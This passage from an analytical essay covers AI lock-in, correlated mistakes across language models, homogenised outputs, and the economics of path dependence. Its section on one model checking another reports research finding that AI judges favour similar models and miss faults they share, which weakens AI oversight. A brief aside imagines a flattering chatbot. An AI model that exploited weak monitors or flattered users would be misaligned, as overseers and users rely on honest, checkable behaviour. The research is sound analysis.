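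With 100 users, one provider and every trust value at 0.15, the product is 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25, which is above the threshold. This product measures growth over two rounds, from users to AI and back, so the spectral radius is its square root, 1.5. If the users are split evenly among four providers and each provider learns only from its own 25, the product is 25 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.56, and there is no lock-in. But if all four learn from everyone's opinions, perhaps because users publish them on the open web, the product returns to 2.25. If every user also trusts all four providers at 0.15 each, it reaches 9, because users hear the same recycled opinions from four sources and count them four times.

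When providers learn from equal numbers of users and all users are equally trusting, these cases follow one formula:

product = m × λ₁ × T

where m is the number of users each provider learns from, and T is the total trust that each user places in all providers together.

| Providers | Each learns from | Each user trusts | Product | Lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | All 100 users | The provider, at 0.15 | 2.25 | Yes |
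| Four | Its own 25 users | Their own provider, at 0.15 | 0.56 | No |
| Four | Its own 25 users | All four, at 0.15 in total | 0.56 | No |
| Four | All 100 users | Their own provider, at 0.15 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Four | All 100 users | All four, at 0.15 each | 9 | Yes |

The formula does not include the number of providers. In this model, safety at a given level of trust depends on whether the providers have separate data. Four companies that learn from the same people are no safer than one, and they are more dangerous if users mistake their agreement for four independent opinions.

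If the four providers keep separate users but also learn from one another's output, with the same trust of 0.15, the spectral radius rises from 0.75 to 1.008, just enough for lock-in. Distillation could therefore undo the protection that separate users provide, even if no company ever saw a rival's user data.

Separate data does not protect groups of every size either. With trust at 0.15, a provider crosses the threshold once it learns from 45 users, so four providers with millions of users each would all lock in unless they gave each person far less weight. If each provider gave its users a fixed total weight, however many there were, dividing users among providers would not change the product. Separation would still make errors easier to detect above the threshold, because four groups with no contact would probably settle on four different false values, and anyone who compared them would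 see that at least three were wrong.

Personalised chatbots, the small echo chambers that worry Qiu and colleagues, are the extreme case of separate data. But by their formula, a chatbot that learned from a single user would cause lock-in only if λ₁λ₂ were greater than 1, which requires either the user or the chatbot to trust the other more than itself. Ordinary trust would not meet that condition, though a flattering chatbot with a devoted user might.

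### Simulated and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had seen the group's opinions, and then updated their own. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied but ended up bunched near one extreme.

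The instructions encouraged this outcome by describing the authority as an expert and telling the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. Nobody received new evidence, so the simulation could not show whether it would have broken the consensus. Everyone also consulted the same authority, so the simulation did not test the effect of having several authorities.

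Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a site that gave them access to ChatGPT. The researchers extracted the concepts from each conversation, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how widely the users' concepts were spread across it. Their main test used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

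Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions had learned users' opinions and were repeating them back to users, diversity should start falling faster after each switch. On the main measure, it did after all three. For one of the switches, however, the fall was statistically significant on only two of six measures. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but the loss was statistically significant on only two.

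Something else could have changed on the same dates. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract different questions, and the GPT-4 data has a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers. The measure also tracks which ideas people mention, not what they believe, so two users who argued opposite sides of a moral question could look nearly identical. Because all the conversations were with one company's models, the data cannot show whether competition would have made a difference.

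### Shared models and the way people write

Experiments on writing give firmer evidence that AI makes its users more alike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises several. Writers who received ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT also came up with more similar ideas. These studies cover only the influence of models on people, not the influence of people on models.

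Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model both halves for writing style. Each writer has a preferred style but also feels some pressure to write like the model. In the long run,

writer's style = (1 − c) × preferred style + c × model's style

where c is the pressure to conform. Suppose one writer would like to use semicolons in 10 per cent of sentences and another in 50 per cent, while the model uses them in 30 per cent. If c is 0.5, the writers end up at 20 and 40 per cent, so the difference between them halves.

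If the language model now retrains on what its users write, and users on average prefer semicolons in 40 per cent of sentences, it moves to 40 per cent and the two writers move to 25 and 45. Retraining shifts the norm but brings the writers no closer together. In this theoretical model, people become more alike because they share an AI, whether or not it learns from them. But in the lock-in model, a false belief becomes permanent only because the AI keeps learning from its users.

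Under the same formula, separate models preserve variety only if the models write differently. If the two writers used different companies' models that both favoured 30 per cent, the difference between them would halve, just as it did when they shared one model. They would stay at 10 and 50 per cent if each used a model that already shared their taste. Thejaswi and colleagues find that personalised models, which learn partly from their own user, can also preserve differences between writers.

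Writers may conform even when everyone would prefer more variety. Each writer benefits from using conventional prose, which is easier to read and may please reviewers, but the loss of that writer's distinctive voice affects all readers. Thejaswi and colleagues show that individuals can therefore conform more than is good for the group. Having more AI providers would not remove this incentive if readers rewarded the same style whichever model produced it.

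## Measurements of how alike today's models are

In the experiments on models that learn from one another, extra models helped mainly when they differed. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much the models people use differ in their mistakes, their answers to open questions and their preferences.

### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most exam questions because both are right, so their wrong answers are better evidence of how alike they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

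| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so the models would pick the same one a ninth of the time.

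On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only two percentage points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. The best models, which are the most likely to end up running important institutions, therefore make the most similar mistakes.

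Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many people would also choose a tempting wrong option. If an answer key contains errors, the best models will agree on correct answers that are marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Random guessing is a weak baseline because it accounts for neither effect.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview, as would be expected if only five or six firms ranked at random. But all the firms were filling the same job, so even recruiters who judged every applicant correctly would have rejected many of the same people.

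### One model checking another

Companies increasingly use one model to grade or supervise another, because people cannot keep up with the work or cannot judge it. A checker is useful only if it notices what the first model missed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

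Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of ten-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 49 per cent of the time and both would pick the same wrong answer about 1 per cent of the time, so they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually give the same answer 70 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

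Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. Choosing a judge from another company does not remove this bias if the judge resembles the model it is marking.

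Much of the problem comes from mistakes that an AI judge shares with the model it grades. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and it rejects a right answer to a question that it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that, as a result, judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones, so an AI supervisor may be least reliable when it checks a more capable system.

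A small calculation shows what likeness costs. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 10 per cent of cases, and a checker fails in 10 per cent of cases. If the failures are independent, both happen together in 1 per cent of cases. If they have a correlation of 0.4, the figure is

0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.046

or 4.6 per cent. The checker still removes more than half of the dangerous mistakes, but more than four times as many get past it.

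Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. They worry that as models' faults get harder to spot, people will rely more on AI checkers, which are also becoming more likely to share those faults. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and it doesn't prove that similarity causes the judges' bias. Proving that would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

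When a larger model was trained on a smaller model's labels, it improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand. This gives developers some commercial reason to want models that differ from each other, at least when one is used to train another.

### How many independent developers five are worth

The effective number based on market shares ignores how alike the members are. Another formula takes likeness into account. Suppose n developers' models each estimate some quantity, such as the harm a new technology would do, and a government averages the estimates. If the errors are equally large on average and every pair has correlation r, the average is as reliable as one from this many independent models:

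effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from setting two variances equal and solving for m. If each estimate has variance v, the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m, and the average of n estimates with correlation r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

Correcting the HELM result for chance, as Goel's measure does, suggests that r is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.4. Five developers are then equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent ones. As the number of developers grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation it cannot exceed 2.5.

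| Correlation | Two developers | Five | Twenty | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Two developers with a correlation of 0.1 provide nearly as much independence as five with a correlation of 0.4. If adding developers also makes a race more dangerous, making the existing ones less alike could be the safer way to gain independence.

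The figure of 1.9 is only an illustration. It treats 0.4 as a correlation between errors, but 0.4 measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and leaves out how often they fail on the same question. Using the Hugging Face result would replace 0.4 with 0.34, making five developers equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. Some pairs of models are also more alike than others, and the figure would change with the task.

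The formula also concerns the quality of an average, but a safeguard against lock-in may need only one developer to get something right. If five models each err in 10 per cent of cases, independently of one another, all five will err together once in 100,000 cases. If they instead share one answer in 40 per cent of cases and are independent in the rest, the correlation between any two is 0.4, and all five err together in 4 per cent of cases. The effective number of independent models is then 1.9, which would suggest a joint error rate of about 1.2 per cent. Other patterns with the same correlation between pairs would give different joint error rates, so measurements of pairs alone cannot show how often the whole field would fail at once.

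### How the baseline changes the verdict

Every claim that models are too alike relies on an assumption about how alike independent models would be. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones right, so each scores 70 per cent overall. A baseline based only on this overall score predicts that the models will be both right or both wrong on 58 per cent of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). But even if their errors are independent within each group of questions, they will match on 82 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones, which averages 66 per cent. The similarity formula then gives 0.19, although the models share only a tendency to do worse on the same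 hard questions.

When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. That could mean the models are more independent than Kim and Goel thought. But a question's difficulty has to be inferred from how often models fail it, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard.

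In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues tested OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess agreement, although those models probably share much of their design and training. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had looked hard for every model. Very similar models can therefore look independent when there are no different models to compare them with.

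Jo and colleagues reach no conclusion about monoculture on HELM, but they conclude that some exists on Hugging Face, which has more varied contributors. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that corresponded to who had built them and how, not to any special skill in mathematics or reading. Their proofs also show that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement, so people have to decide in advance which kinds of similarity the baseline should account for.

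Failures that every model shares matter for lock-in even when the question is hard, because no developer can correct the others. More varied models would help with a shared blind spot, but a question that is simply hard requires better models.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They examined the concern that all models decide alike and the concern that equally accurate models disagree so much that the decision a person gets depends on which one an institution happens to use. They found some support for both. The models were clearly similar, but few people received a bad decision from all of them, and rewording the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's decisions.

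### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Good models should agree on most exam questions because those have right answers, but requests for a story or a slogan don't. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. They converted each response into an embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

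In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, the responses formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to Jiang and colleagues' baseline, which was the scores of responses to unrelated requests. Those average about 0.1, but any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

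Some of the effect remained, as pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have refuted it. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated requests as a guide to the scale of the scores, not a matched baseline.

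The reanalysis also found that the responses don't fall into two groups, but they are hardly more varied than if they did. In the original data from 43 models, 90 per cent of responses used the river image and only 3 per cent used weaving. In a new set from 15 models, 81 per cent used the river, and many rarer images made up the rest. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so responses on most other topics would be more varied.

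Changing the prompt increased variety a little. Asking for a metaphor from a poet who avoids clichés cut the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Users can therefore get some variety from existing models if they ask for it.

Neither paper shows how varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, so the models may be faithfully copying human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, so they left them out.

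### Are people more varied?

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with human answers from a collection written by volunteers. It used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with at least three human answers, and had 23 freely downloadable models answer each request 50 times. On the same kind of similarity scale as before, two answers from one model averaged 0.857, two from different models 0.750, and two from different people 0.657.

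If the scale is taken at face value, switching to another model adds about half as much variety as switching to another person would. The gap between models and people appeared in 12 of the 13 languages, with Basque the exception. A model's skill in a language helps explain such differences, since the gap was larger where models translated better. Some small models looked varied only because their answers had broken down into nonsense.

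In this comparison, the models' answers may look more alike than their ideas are, because the models wrote about four times as much as the people did and may share a chatty style. The result for repeated answers from one model held up when Davey and colleagues shortened every answer and counted shared strings of letters instead. They did not repeat that check for the comparison between models, which matters more to whether having many developers protects against lock-in.

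Comparing one-word answers avoids the problem of style. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name an example from each of 96 categories, such as trees and tools. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the models' answers for trees, whereas 31 per cent of people in an earlier survey named it first. When Parikh asked for any word, 46 per cent of the replies were "serendipity", which is far from the most common word in English.

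Parikh then gave each model one vote per category and compared the votes with people's first answers in 14 categories. The effective number of answers was 2.2 among the models and 8.9 among the people. Models' answers tended to match even when they differed from the most common one. Of the condiment answers other than ketchup, 91 per cent were mustard.

The survey participants were American students around 2004, and most of them listed as many examples as they could. Models varied more than the students when asked for a country, because two-thirds of the students named the United States. Always answering "oak" is also harmless. The census is good evidence that models from different companies share habits, but much weaker evidence that they share dangerous ones.

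Some models in the census did differ from the rest. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were ones no other model gave, although some were wrong, such as "barometer" in the weather category. Twenty-seven models gave no unique answers. The most unusual models tended to be small or lightly trained, and the most conventional were assistants from the major companies.

Choosing what to remember from an article takes a little more judgement. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that people had highlighted in 120 web documents with those that 18 models ranked as most important. The researchers work for Glasp, which runs the highlighting service. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chose 14. Two readers had 4.1 of their choices in common, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in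 common.

Much of that overlap arises because readers and models all favour certain parts of a document. After allowing for sentence position and length, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, a typical pair of models about 1.3, and the two leading models 2.8. The smallest models agreed no more than readers did. Pairs of models from 2024 shared about 0.8 more sentences than expected, and pairs from 2026 about 2.5. Newer models were often larger too, so age alone may not explain the rise.

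The readers highlighted for their own purposes, while every model had the same instruction. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe drew the models' sentences at random from a longer list, as they had done for readers with many highlights, the gap between the two leading models and the readers halved.

### What models prefer

None of these tests directly measures what models value, which matters most for value lock-in. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* comes closer. It makes models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI choose one option from each of thousands of pairs of people, companies or countries, and turns the choices into rankings. Parikh reports that the rankings are nearly identical across models, and cites earlier work in which models' opinions clustered around those of one demographic group.

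If a few such models advised most governments, a shared preference for certain countries or people could spread without any company intending it, and switching suppliers would not remove it. But tests that force a model to choose between two names may predict little about what it would do with real power, and they don't measure whether its preferences are bad.

### Where the likeness comes from

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of the similarity, since developers train their models on many of the same web pages. Parikh tested base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to converse. These models already ranked the field's favourite answer first among its most popular answers in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Differences in national data seem to matter little, because Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that models from different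 countries agreed about as much as models from the same country.

Training in conversation then strengthens the tendency. The base version of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B gave the field's most common answer 23 per cent of the time. This rose to 54 per cent after the model was trained on example conversations, and to 57 per cent after two later stages of training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But when Parikh asked for a word, the base model never answered "serendipity", which became the most common reply after the first stage.

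Among models on Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about eight percentage points and a shared company by about seven. Some models may also be related in ways that aren't public. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but the two gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost no extra protection.

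But models built from the same base model can also answer differently, as DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 do. V3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. Much of the gap came from V3.2 sampling more widely from its possible answers, and it narrowed when Parikh had both models give their likeliest answer.

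It is unknown how much distillation between companies contributes to the likeness between models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared sources or AI-generated training data could explain the likeness they found, but they did not test this. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out pairs where a company trained one model from its own earlier one, but not pairs where a model learned from a rival's output. Parikh found "serendipity" in 395 of the 2.15 million examples used to train OLMo. In one part of the data, an artificial tool that supplied random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Generated data may spread habits in this way, but a proper test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with a rival's output and one without.

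Some of the similarity between models may come from their capability. More accurate models made more similar mistakes than less accurate ones did, even when they had different developers and designs. Of 25 models that let users turn off step-by-step reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. If greater capability makes models more alike, banning distillation would restore only part of the field's diversity.

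The way developers reward models may also make them more alike. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each response in a set, and compared the ratings with the scores of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The scores matched the ratings less well when the raters disagreed. A reward model that treats quality as a single scale will tend to favour answers that suit most people moderately well, so several companies could arrive at the same answers without copying anyone.

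Developers have some control over how conventional their models' answers are. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models generally became more conventional, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models moved away from the common answers. When asked to name a cheese, for example, Claude Fable 5 always answered gouda, while most models answered cheddar. Parikh sees no sign that any developer tracks conformity before releasing a model, so these changes were probably accidental.

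## How technologies and firms become entrenched

Companies can end up with similar technology without copying one another, because they rely on the same hardware, skills and customers. Economists attribute much of this similarity to increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver prefers either side of the road. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, everyone else has a strong reason to join it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and no single driver can change the result afterwards.

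### Why a market settles on one technology

The model in that paper, which became famous through Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, has two technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them are A-fans and half are B-fans. Each picks whatever is best at that moment and keeps it. With the numbers that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, uses to illustrate the model,

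payoff = natural liking + 0.1 × number of earlier buyers

where the natural liking is 10 for a buyer's favourite and 8 for the other technology. A B-fan therefore switches to A when 8 + 0.1 × (buyers of A) is greater than 10 + 0.1 × (buyers of B), which happens when A leads by more than 20 buyers. The table follows one possible run.

| Buyers so far | A | B | B-fan's payoff from A | B-fan's payoff from B | B-fan chooses |
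|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 13.5 | 14.5 | B |
| 221 | 121 | 100 | 20.1 | 20.0 | A |
| 1,221 | 1,121 | 100 | 120.1 | 20.0 | A |

Until the third row, all buyers choose the technology they prefer. By then, 21 more A-fans than B-fans have arrived by chance, and everyone chooses A from that point on. A subsidy of 0.2 for each new buyer of B would have been enough to keep B-fans choosing B at that point, but a thousand buyers later the subsidy would have to be more than 100 per buyer.

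Each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, so lock-in takes an average of 21², or 441, buyers. If A-fans were more loyal and switched to B only when it led by more than 40, A would win about two-thirds of the time, but one technology would still take the whole market.

In Arthur's model, one technology still loses out however many independent buyers there are, even though the buyers have different tastes. If the buyers are AI companies choosing a technical approach, adding companies doesn't prevent this and only means that the industry reaches its 441st choice sooner.

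Two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity stop growing. If payoffs stopped rising after a technology's first ten buyers, a B-fan could never get more than 9 from A, and both technologies would survive. They can also share a market if customers have different needs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did so until the 1920s because one could handle more grades of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

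The winning technology can also leave buyers worse off overall. In another version of the model, A gives each buyer a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A, while B gives 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier buyer of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A even better for the next, so nobody chooses B. A hundred buyers of A receive a total benefit of 1,495. If they had all chosen B, they would have received 1,885.

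### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter because its metal arms kept jamming, and sold the manufacturing rights to Remington in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines avoided the jamming, and some used a layout whose home row contained the letters for over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly standardising on QWERTY.

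David attributes this to touch typing, which teachers first developed for Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists' skills had to match their machines, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more valuable. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David thought QWERTY was clearly inferior. In the 1940s, US Navy experiments seemed to show that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, a layout patented in the 1930s, would pay for itself within ten days.

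*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. It showed that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent.

The QWERTY layout may have been chosen deliberately. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on a Remington would have made neighbouring arms strike in succession, which risked a jam. This would have happened about once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 14 words with an alphabetical layout, and every 27 with Dvorak. QWERTY was therefore good at preventing jams, and it remained in use after they stopped being a problem, as David's theory would predict.

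*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* raises a wider objection, that a market has failed only if somebody could have recognised the error and feasibly corrected it. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish such errors from harmless dependence on the past and from choices that people regret but could not have known to be wrong. They argue that correctable errors are rare because correcting them is profitable. In the example where B is better for everyone, B's owner could pay the first twenty buyers to choose it. The subsidies would start at 6, fall to zero and total 63. The hundredth buyer would then be willing to pay up to 23.7 extra, so the owner could soon recover the money.

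This remedy works only if an owner can foresee the payoffs. Puffert replies that in the best examples of lock-in, people could not foresee them. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, considers the three-way classification of limited use. AI investors do accept early losses for later profits. But a safer technical approach might benefit the public far more than its developer, in which case no owner would earn enough to cover the subsidy.

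Records of who taught the first touch typists would help settle why QWERTY won. David showed that independent schools taught QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers could have taught their own layouts, but give no evidence that many did. If most manufacturers taught their own layouts and still lost to QWERTY, David's explanation would be much weaker.

Whether QWERTY does harm today is a separate question. A retraining trial could answer it if the typists who stayed with QWERTY received the same amount of extra practice. If retraining took 20 working days, a typist who became 5 per cent faster would need 400 working days to make up the lost time, while one who became 40 per cent faster would need 50. If the gain is only 5 per cent, it is reasonable to stay with QWERTY, and the dispute looks minor.

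However, this test leaves out much of what people fear about AI lock-in. A mistake that nobody could have foreseen, and that later costs too much to undo, could be a disaster without being a market failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

### When many owners make escape harder

Britain's coal wagons are a stronger example of harmful entrenchment than the keyboard. They were small, old and poorly maintained, and many belonged to collieries and other private owners. Puffert cites research by Scott, who estimated that replacing them with larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. Scott also found that few customers benefited from the small wagons, which an earlier historian, Van Vleck, had defended as convenient for small deliveries. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and regulations obliged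 it to carry them or compensate their owners. The small wagons survived until Britain nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

The number of owners was part of the problem here. Even if everyone had agreed that the wagons were bad, nobody could have replaced them alone. AI developers could face a similar problem if a safer design worked only with new chips, new software and newly trained engineers, all at the same time.

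Many firms can also share a single technology. JVC's VHS video format beat Sony's Betamax partly because JVC shared it with several major competitors, while Sony began without major partners. Buyers could choose among companies, but eventually all that was available was one format. Something similar happened in civilian nuclear power. Puffert reports Cowan's argument that governments rushed a reactor designed for submarines into civilian use during the Cold War, and that engineers' growing experience with it then kept it ahead of designs that might have become better.

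Entrenched methods are sometimes replaced. Farmers who rely on chemical pesticides make it hard for their neighbours to use predatory insects instead, because the drifting spray kills the insects. New pests, or pests that resist the chemicals, have sometimes broken this local lock-in. That kind of escape depends on the old method failing visibly while an alternative is still available.

### The narrowing of AI research

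Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether AI was losing its alternatives. In work that began circulating in 2020, they took 1.84 million papers from a large public archive, covering 1986 to August 2020, and picked out those about AI. A program grouped words that tend to appear together into 750 topics, of which the researchers removed 193 as uninformative. They then measured diversity in several ways. One of the measures was

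diversity = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, based on how rarely they appear in the same papers. The sum runs over all pairs, counted in both orders. Two topics at distance 1 score 0.5 if each has half the field, and 0.18 if the split is 90 to 10. Unlike the effective number, this measure takes account of how different the topics are.

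The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stalled from about 2017, though some alternative tests showed a decline. In equal-sized samples of papers published after 2015, research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, in which large networks learn patterns from data, and on the computing it needs. Universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and older techniques.

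The contrast between companies and universities was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations. Those with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Klinger and colleagues also point out that every organisation can broaden its research without the field as a whole becoming broader, if they all expand into the same topics.

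More recent measurements suggest that research has continued to concentrate. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of papers published between 2015 and 2025. The average difference in vocabulary between two computer science papers fell almost steadily over the decade, but hardly changed in mathematics and physics. The fall began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to computer science converging on deep learning and generative AI.

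A rise in the average similarity of computer science papers doesn't prove that AI research itself became narrower. If AI grew from 20 to 40 per cent of computer science, the chance that two randomly chosen papers were both about AI would rise from 4 to 16 per cent. Average similarity would then rise even if AI papers were as varied as before.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year concerned language models, and they made up less than 4 per cent of the 2022 total. In 2025 there were 3,720, or 19 per cent. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) likewise finds that the five topics declining fastest between 2019 and 2024 were all in machine learning, including classical inference and fairness theory, and that seven of the ten growing fastest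 were in computer vision.

Yet four-fifths of the 2025 conference papers were not about language models. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, went from almost no papers before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025. So a new method can still spread quickly, at least if it runs on existing hardware and builds on existing skills.

Forecasting which method will spread is much harder. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a warning sign from data up to 2021 and tested it on later surges. Of the topics it flagged, 27 per cent went on to surge, about twice the rate for topics in general. This weakens the argument that investors will foresee a better technology and rescue it.

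All these studies count publications. A company may explore unusual ideas in secret, or publish varied papers while using nearly all its computing power on one kind of model.

### The AI market in late 2026

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep their weights private. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

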